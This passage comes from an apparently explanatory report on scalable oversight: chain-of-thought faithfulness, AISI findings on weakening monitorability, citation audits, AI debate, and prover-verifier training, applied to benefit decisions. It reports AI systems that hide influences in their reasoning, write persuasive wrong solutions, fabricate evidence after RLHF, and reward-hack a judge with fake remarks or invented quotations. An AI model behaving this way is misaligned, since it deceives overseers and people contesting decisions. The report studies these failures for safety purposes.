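Other researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believed it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. An AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases it assessed, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. A second grading method gave 82.6%, so the measured rate depends on the grading method.

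Young also ran a rougher keyword search, which found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. A refusal letter is more like a final answer than a trace, so if an agency's model relied on a caseworker's stray comment, that comment might appear in the internal file but not in the letter.

Asking the model afterwards does not reliably fix this. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran over 9,000 tests on 11 models. The models almost never mentioned hints unprompted, much less often than Young found, but when asked directly, they said they had noticed them. When Mehta required models to report hints, they also reported hints that did not exist.

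Stated reasoning may become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, partly to find out how easily another system could catch them misbehaving by reading their actions and reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report on the same tests, adds that some are weakening faster than expected. One reason is that models can now solve much harder problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models tested earlier could only do it with problems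 that would take at most 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

How much this matters to an affected person depends on the ground they are contesting. If the stated reason is that three payments add up to 2,150, the claimant can check it, so, as Fok and Weld argue, it hardly matters whether it was the model's real reason. It does matter for the fraud score. Suppose the agency's model writes that irregular earnings made the claim suspicious, when the new address actually raised the score. The claimant could get a letter from an employer about shift patterns, prove the stated reason wrong and still have the same score. Rerunning the model with regular earnings would show that they don't change the score, before the claimant went to that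 trouble.

### Whether citations support the text

A citation helps readers verify a statement if the source supports it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four early AI search engines and found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

Later audits still find many failures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI search engines and deep-research agents, which write long reports from many web pages, and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other sets of tests. In one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. In the other, which used requests based on real use, the best system scored 65% for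 citation quality. The audits used different questions and scoring, so their figures can't show how much citations have improved since 2023. The figures also predate the newest models.

Even 94% citation accuracy can be too low for a decision that depends on several sources. If a letter has ten citations and each has a 94% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%. If each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten are correct falls to 11%.

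Readers' quick checks may not reveal these failures. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes tests of whether each link opens, whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the claim. As agents searched more, their factual accuracy fell, but their scores for working links and relevant pages stayed about the same.

A bad citation also doesn't prove that a statement is false. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) distinguishes statements that an agent's material doesn't support from supported statements with a wrong or missing citation. If an agency cites the wrong regulation for an income limit of 2,000, the limit could still be right.

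### Quotations and links

A verbatim quotation is easier to check than a link. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system did, so the reader only has to decide whether those words support the claim.

If a citation gives only a link, the reader has to search the document for the supporting passage, and the search takes longest when the citation is wrong. Suppose the document has 6,000 words and the reader covers 240 a minute. They may find a supporting passage early if one exists, but they have to read for 25 minutes to establish that none does. Reading a 40-word quotation takes ten seconds. If the quotation doesn't support the claim, the reader can reject the citation immediately. Some other passage might support the claim, but the organisation is responsible for finding it.

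Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar benefit from highlighting the exact place. One participant who had struggled to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot in the standard log found the highlights especially helpful. Another said they might have missed a detail without the highlights.

An accurate quotation can still mislead. The organisation chooses what to quote and could leave out an exception in the next sentence, so each quotation should link directly to the passage. A quotation could also be out of date. If the housing agency quoted last year's rules, a program checking the quotation would find the limit of 2,000 exactly as printed, and the claimant could spot the mistake only if the notice gave the year of the rules.

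## Experiments in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge

In a debate, a second AI system looks for errors that someone reading an agent's log or following its citations would have to find alone. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether debate helps people and weaker AI models judge answers correctly.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two human debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. A debate went as follows:

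1. The judge reads the question and gives each answer a probability.
2. Each debater defends one answer in an opening statement of up to 750 characters, without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of those characters can be word-for-word quotations, which the software marks as genuine.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, gives new probabilities, and decides whether to stop.
4. If the judge continues, each debater writes again and step 3 repeats.

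In a consultancy trial, the judge hears from only one debater, the consultant, who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultants get twice as much space as each debater in a debate, so the judge sees the same amount of text per round.

Michael and colleagues scored judges by the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% for the right answer scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. One who stops immediately at 99% for the wrong answer scores −6.64. The 0.05 acts as a cost of checking, so judges do best to stop when another round is unlikely to teach them much.

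Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. A claimant who gets a refusal and the agency's explanation of it is also in this position, although agencies are presumably wrong less than half the time.

### Trials with a hidden text

In the first experiments, debate didn't help judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested one argument for each answer, and its follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. In the follow-up, all judges saw short quotations from the story and could look at the story itself for up to five minutes. They were right 74.8% of the time without the arguments and counter-arguments and 72.2% of the time with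 them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Debate did better when judges couldn't read the story at all. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

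The mistakes in Michael and colleagues' trials show how much judges depend on an opposing debater. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too early for anyone to answer their final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

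Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. On questions with no hidden article, such as maths and logic, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate beat letting the judge answer without help, but it did not beat giving the judge the article. Khan and colleagues' model judges also did well with access to the text, answering correctly 92.5% of the time when they could read the story.

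Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the evidence that debaters reveal. Like these judges, the housing claimant can't see the evidence at first, because the agency holds the file. But these results give an agency that can send the payment list little reason to send an argument about it instead.

Hearing both sides may also matter more than the exchange between debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) included a test in which two consultants separately defended opposite answers. Judges answered 82.2% of easier questions correctly with the two consultants and 82.5% with debate. On harder questions, they answered 62.0% and 65.7% correctly.

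### Debates about unfamiliar facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with no hidden text. The researchers recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten areas of science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds, with up to 100 words a turn.

In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the US government paid for early research and then decided such flights weren't viable. One debater cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Participants chose a statement before and after the session and were not allowed to look anything up.

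| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, right general belief at the start | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong general belief at the start | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

One example of a "wrong general belief" would be that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After the debates, 19 people had switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 had switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 had switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, but average confidence had risen from 57 to 73 out of 100.

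Debate clearly helped more than consultancy, but 57.6% is a poor score when there are only two choices. The debate group began below 50%, so random guessing would have produced more than half of their improvement. With 92 people, the true figure could plausibly be from 47% to 67%.

Suppose 10 out of 100 benefit decisions are wrong, and claimants judge both right and wrong decisions correctly 57.6% of the time. They would reject about 6 of the wrong decisions and 38 of the right ones, so a decision they rejected would have a 13% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for any decision. If claimants were correct 88% of the time, as Khan and colleagues' judges were, that chance would be 45%.

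Combining judges' votes helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues took people who had judged the same debate and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three. When they weighted each group's votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With simple majority votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with each other, which made them more confident but no more accurate.

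Larger groups would do better only if their members made independent mistakes and were each right more than half the time. If each member were right 57.6% of the time, a group would need about 115 members for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Members with a wrong general belief were right less than half the time even after the debate, so a larger group of them would be wrong more often.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Three other commercial models showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges probably knew many of the facts already and so had less to learn from the debates than people did.

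Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's result from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. If an affected person asked a small AI model to judge between an agency's argument and a critic's, the model might therefore give worse advice than if it had seen neither.

### Judges with strong beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied debate about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, judged whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

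Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage came mostly from judges with mainstream views. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions, or 13% and 36% of the sessions they began with the right answer. Sceptical judges ended at 69.0% accuracy with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

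People were most at risk when a consultant argued against an answer they had right. In the 140 sessions where this happened, they kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. A claimant might be harder to sway on whether a second payment of 400 ever arrived, but a fluent letter from the agency could lead them to drop a valid objection about something like the income limit.

People in both groups were overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between someone's stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The score was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

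### A single critique

A critic can also check an answer without having to oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model write a solution to a coding or logic problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its own solution without a critic.

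In most of these tests, about 60% to 75% of the solutions were right, so a judge could score fairly well by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, a measure based on the judge's precision and recall for each label, "correct" or "wrong". Precision is the share of solutions given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of solutions deserving a label that are given it.

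F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "wrong". If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all gets 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". The judge's macro-F1 is then 0.375, although the accuracy is 60%.

Debate scored 14 to 16 points higher than consultancy on a 100-point scale in three of the five model pairings, though one of those gains shrank to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. With debate, judges in those three pairings accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. Unlike an AI verdict, a critic can therefore make a check sounder with little loss of completeness.

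The researchers later added three tests on maths problems, described in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), and counted gains over consultancy on five of eight pairings. The macro-F1 scores also show how judges did with the solution alone:

| Task and models (critic / judge) | Solution alone | With its defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
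| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

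Adding one critique to the solution raised the judge's score by 7 to 19 points on four pairings and made little difference on the other four. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, though they may matter more for very weak judges, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found when it used debate to train models. In maths, the defence of the solution lowered the judge's score on all three pairings, which is a reason to doubt that an agency's own justification helps anyone check its decision.

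### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge should work through that input before rejecting the program.

Both conditions held in the three of the original five pairings that succeeded. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, to within about a point. The judges in those two pairings also checked less when they had a critic to read. In a sample of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. Because the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

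Later figures suggest that even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think much of the judges' behaviour was probably "rubber stamping". A reader of their post objected that a critic that is free to agree is more like a grading assistant than an opponent in a debate.

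Letting a judge check a few statements can make it less accurate than letting it check none. In a small test, two Llama models debated questions about invented continents. The judge hadn't read the descriptions of the continents, but in some debates it could ask another model whether they supported a given statement. The dishonest debater won 1.9% of the debates when the judge could ask no questions, 8.8% when it could ask one and 5.3% when it could ask five. With 20 questions, the judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

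Sometimes the judge confirmed a statement that was true but irrelevant, then trusted the side that had made it. At other times the honest debater's statement was right in substance but included an unsupported detail, and the judge wrongly dismissed the whole point. The housing claimant could make the first mistake by looking up the payment of 400 on the 14th. The payment did arrive, so the bank statement would seem to confirm the agency's figure. The claimant would find the error only by checking whether it arrived twice.

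### A critic's note in a decision notice

An independent critic could add a short note to a decision notice, giving the strongest objection it found and the evidence needed to settle it. In the housing case, the note might read: "The record has two payments of 400 on the 14th, from two data feeds. Does your bank statement show one or two?" It could also question an assumption: "The agency counted one person in your household. Is that right?" The claimant can check both points without trusting the critic.

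Suppose, for illustration, that one decision in ten is wrong and that the critic objects to 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 decisions, it objects to 6 wrong ones and 9 right ones, so a claimant who gets an objection has a 40% chance of having been wronged. If an appeal has a 50% chance of reversing a wrong decision and £1,000 is at stake, appealing after an objection is worth £200 on average, well above a cost of £80. If the critic raises no objection, the chance of error is about 5% and an appeal is worth £24.

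But the critic would raise no objection for four of the ten people with wrong decisions, which would discourage them from appealing. A line such as "Our independent check found no problems" could have the same effect as a green tick beside a false entry. The agency should therefore send the payment list whether or not the critic objects.

The critic may not need to be a different model, since Elasky and colleagues used copies of the model that wrote the solution as critics. But a copy may miss the same errors as the original, and their experiments can't show how many both missed.

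None of these trials involved a decision about an individual. The right answers were in a story, a scientific source or a set of tests, but a prediction of fraud has nothing comparable to be checked against. The judges also had no stake in the outcome. In the trials with the largest gains for people, the debaters knew everything relevant and the judge knew almost nothing, whereas a claimant may be the only one who knows the decisive fact. Elasky and colleagues say their results may not carry over to questions without a clear final answer.

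Most trials also record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers have paid far less attention to whether judges find the actual error. Their collection of test problems includes critiques that correctly call a program faulty but blame the wrong part of it. A judge persuaded by such a critique would be scored as correct in most trials. A claimant who made the same kind of mistake in an appeal, disputing the wages of 1,350 when the error was the duplicated 400, could lose even though the decision was wrong.

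## Training experiments: models that write solutions others can check

Most of the debaters and critics in those trials were ready-made models following instructions. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to give answers that are easier to check. The model attempts many problems, a reward rule scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Some common reward rules, however, make errors harder to find.

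### Rewards that make errors harder to find

A common training method rewards a model only for correct final answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this method at OpenAI on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

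Another rule is to reward a model for output that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to score highly with the second. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check an answer to a two-option question about a long story, which they could consult. Ten students had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. For the story questions, the researchers used two different reward models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to try only simple cases.

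| Task | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One program written after training passed every test its checker tried, but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but its clearer structure made the error easy for the checker to find.

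In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that mistakes in the set-up inflated these effects. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the story. When they reran the training with one of the two story rewards, supplying the full stories and using a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human tests. The cuts may not explain the whole effect, because with the newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy no longer fell as rewards rose, even when the stories were still cut.

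Wen and colleagues reply, in a version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that real evaluators with little time can't check long texts either, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on them. There is less reason to doubt the programming result, since Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of it. The conditions they object to could also arise in an agency. If staff who hadn't opened the case file scored a model's refusal letters, the model could earn higher scores only by making the letters sound right.

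A newer experiment found the same problem without human raters. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) rewarded Qwen3 models for maths answers that the models themselves judged correct. The share judged correct rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%, so by the end at least 74% of answers were wrong but accepted.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to make a model more accurate while keeping its reasoning legible, meaning that a verifier can easily spot errors in it. They adapted a game that Anil and others had proposed in 2021. A large model plays both a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions that convince a verifier, and a sneaky prover, which should convince the same verifier with wrong ones. The verifier is a much smaller model that stands in for a person with limited ability. In the main experiment, it had about a thousandth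 of the prover's pretraining compute.

Training goes in rounds:

1. The researchers gather solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. They train a fresh verifier to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
3. They assign the prover one of its two roles at random for each problem, and reward its solutions according to their correctness and the verifier's scores.
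4. They add the new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the material for the next verifier, and start again with a fresh prover.

The reward in step 3 compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of attempts at the same problem in the same role:

reward = ±(score − average), if the score is above average

reward = −1, otherwise

The sign is plus if the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and minus if it doesn't. Suppose four attempts get scores of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, with an average of 1:

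| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets a lower reward for the unconvincing correct solution (−1) than for the slightly convincing wrong one (−0.5). This worked better than a rule that put correctness first, under which the two provers soon developed different styles. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier could then tell the provers apart by style, so training did little to teach it to find errors.

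The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones could contain a single slip among correct steps. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution added up the rooms correctly, then gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. So it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged each flatmate $100 instead of $75.

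As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The researchers also trained separate attackers to fool the finished verifiers. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all of these attackers, at least within the 8,000 training steps allowed. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak, and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions were again hard to read.

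### The test with human checkers

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. The contractors worked for at most four hours each, to limit practice and fatigue, and received no feedback on their accuracy. The researchers left out four people whose results looked like guessing, and collected 15,983 judgements.

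People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, they did about as well as they had on solutions from the starting model, which was much less accurate. The game preserved legibility while the model improved, but didn't raise it above the starting level.

The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had one minute per solution. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The main test shows that people could tell the helpful prover's correct solutions from its mistakes. It doesn't establish soundness, which would require people to reliably reject wrong solutions from a model trained to fool them.

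The contractors also had everything they needed on the screen, unlike a claimant, who needs a bank statement to confirm a duplicated payment.

### The legibility tax

Training with the game made the model less accurate than training for correct answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correct answers alone. According to OpenAI, the game kept half of the improvement that came from training for correct answers alone.

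Whether the legibility tax is justified depends on how many more errors people catch. Suppose readers accept 15% of the legible model's wrong solutions and 30% of the other model's, in line with OpenAI's report that readers made nearly twice as many errors with the less legible solutions. Out of 100 problems, the legible model gets 40 wrong, and readers accept 6 of those solutions. The other model gets 20 wrong, and readers also accept 6. On these rough figures, the better checking only makes up for the extra mistakes. An agency would also impose 40 wrong decisions instead of 20 and leave the people affected to contest them, so a tax this large would be hard to justify for decisions about benefits.

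Later research suggests that more accurate models often, but not always, write less legible reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models and had weaker models continue from progressively longer openings. Traces from more accurate models tended to help the weaker models less, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate at 70%, ranked first. The more useful traces also tended to be easier for weak models to verify in maths and logic, but this tendency was weaker where the reasoning depended on facts.

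*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that reasoning traces from R1 were the best for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to understand and the most tiring. People found summaries of the same traces easier to follow. This is a reason to let a model reason in any form and then have it write an explanation for readers.

### One model to solve, another to rewrite

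Kirchner and colleagues had suggested dividing the work between models, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver only to produce correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it and write a convincing solution for a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using the output of both translators.

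Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an old and fairly small model, for the solver and translators, and the even smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They tested the results on 1,024 school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained by a version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. This follows from the design, since even a translator that copied the solver's work would keep its accuracy. There is some evidence that the rewritten solutions are easier to check. The verifier became harder to fool between the two rounds, and Kim and Lee thought the rewritten solutions generally became shorter and better organised, though they didn't test the solutions on people.

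The 22.3% figure may also exaggerate the advantage, because the single model in that comparison had to write its proof without working through the problem first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

Separating the two jobs also creates a problem when the solver is wrong, because a faithful translator must then present a wrong answer. Kim and Lee's reward penalises the translator for making a wrong answer too convincing, so the right answer must be known during training. In a benefit notice, the translator might list the payments clearly enough for a reader to spot the duplicated 400, or it might write a smooth account of an income of 2,150 that hides the duplicate. Only testing readers on notices with known errors would show which it had learned to do.

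### Training with a critic

Debate can train a model without giving it the right answers, because a judge provides the rewards. But this rewards the model for persuading the judge, so a strong model might learn to exploit a weaker judge, as *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* explains. An early attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant improvement.

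*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, tested the idea with more capable models and harder problems, similar to those in a US maths competition for strong school students. Reward hacking means earning high rewards by exploiting errors in how the judge or rule awards them. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters. The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged.

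One model plays two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a problem, and Bob writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. In this setup, the researchers used the known answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one model with the judge but no critic, and another directly on the known answers.

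Without a critic, Alice soon learned to manipulate the judge by inserting remarks that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob taking part, Alice didn't develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. The highest accuracies on new problems were 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the known answers. The share of the gap recovered was therefore

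(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

A gain of 2.1 percentage points is small, and the steadier accuracy is probably more useful, because developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect without further training. Picking the program the judge rated highest, out of up to 20, lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed the problem. The study used only ten coding questions.

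### A critic that exploits the judge

In early runs without a word limit, Bob also exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. His critiques became much longer, and he won on almost every problem. The DeepMind researchers think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error.

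Even with a limit, Bob didn't become an honest reviewer. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward for objecting, and late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob regularly invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, although she too used capital letters and accusations.

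In a separate test, the researchers used the known answers to reward Bob, the critic, for leading the judge to the right verdict. Bob improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. A critic can therefore meet Elasky and colleagues' condition of knowing better than the judge and still fail to convince it.

Someone whose benefit has stopped may resemble the weakened judge, with little time and no way to work out the whole decision alone. A critic trained to persuade claimants could learn to raise alarming objections that lead them into pointless appeals. It would be safer to reward the critic only for objections that turn out to be true. It would then be rewarded for pointing out that the decision counted two payments of 400 when the bank statement showed only one, but not for writing that the income figure "looks suspicious".

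### Training on decisions about people

An agency could adapt the prover-verifier game to its income decisions by inventing claimants with known payments, households and income limits, so that it knows the correct decision in each case. It would then train a model to write notices about these claimants. The sneaky writer would defend wrong decisions that double-counted a payment or used last year's limit. In the maths experiments, the prover and verifier read the same problem. The agency's verifier should instead see the fictional claimant's bank statement and not the agency's record, so that the writer is rewarded for notices that are easy to compare with the statement. None of these experiments tried this, and the agency would still have to test the notices on real people.

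The agency should also reward correct working, not just a correct result. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented maths problems with valid solutions, whose every step a program could check. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the models' correct answers still came with invalid working. More than half of that invalid working had no errors of form or arithmetic, but used the wrong quantities. For example, a solution might add the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of glands in each manatee, and still reach the right answer because both numbers are 21. The rewards in the other experiments depended on the final answer, so they could reward working like this. A claimant who found the fault might then appeal against a decision that was nonetheless correct. Income calculations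 are simple enough for a program to check every step during training.

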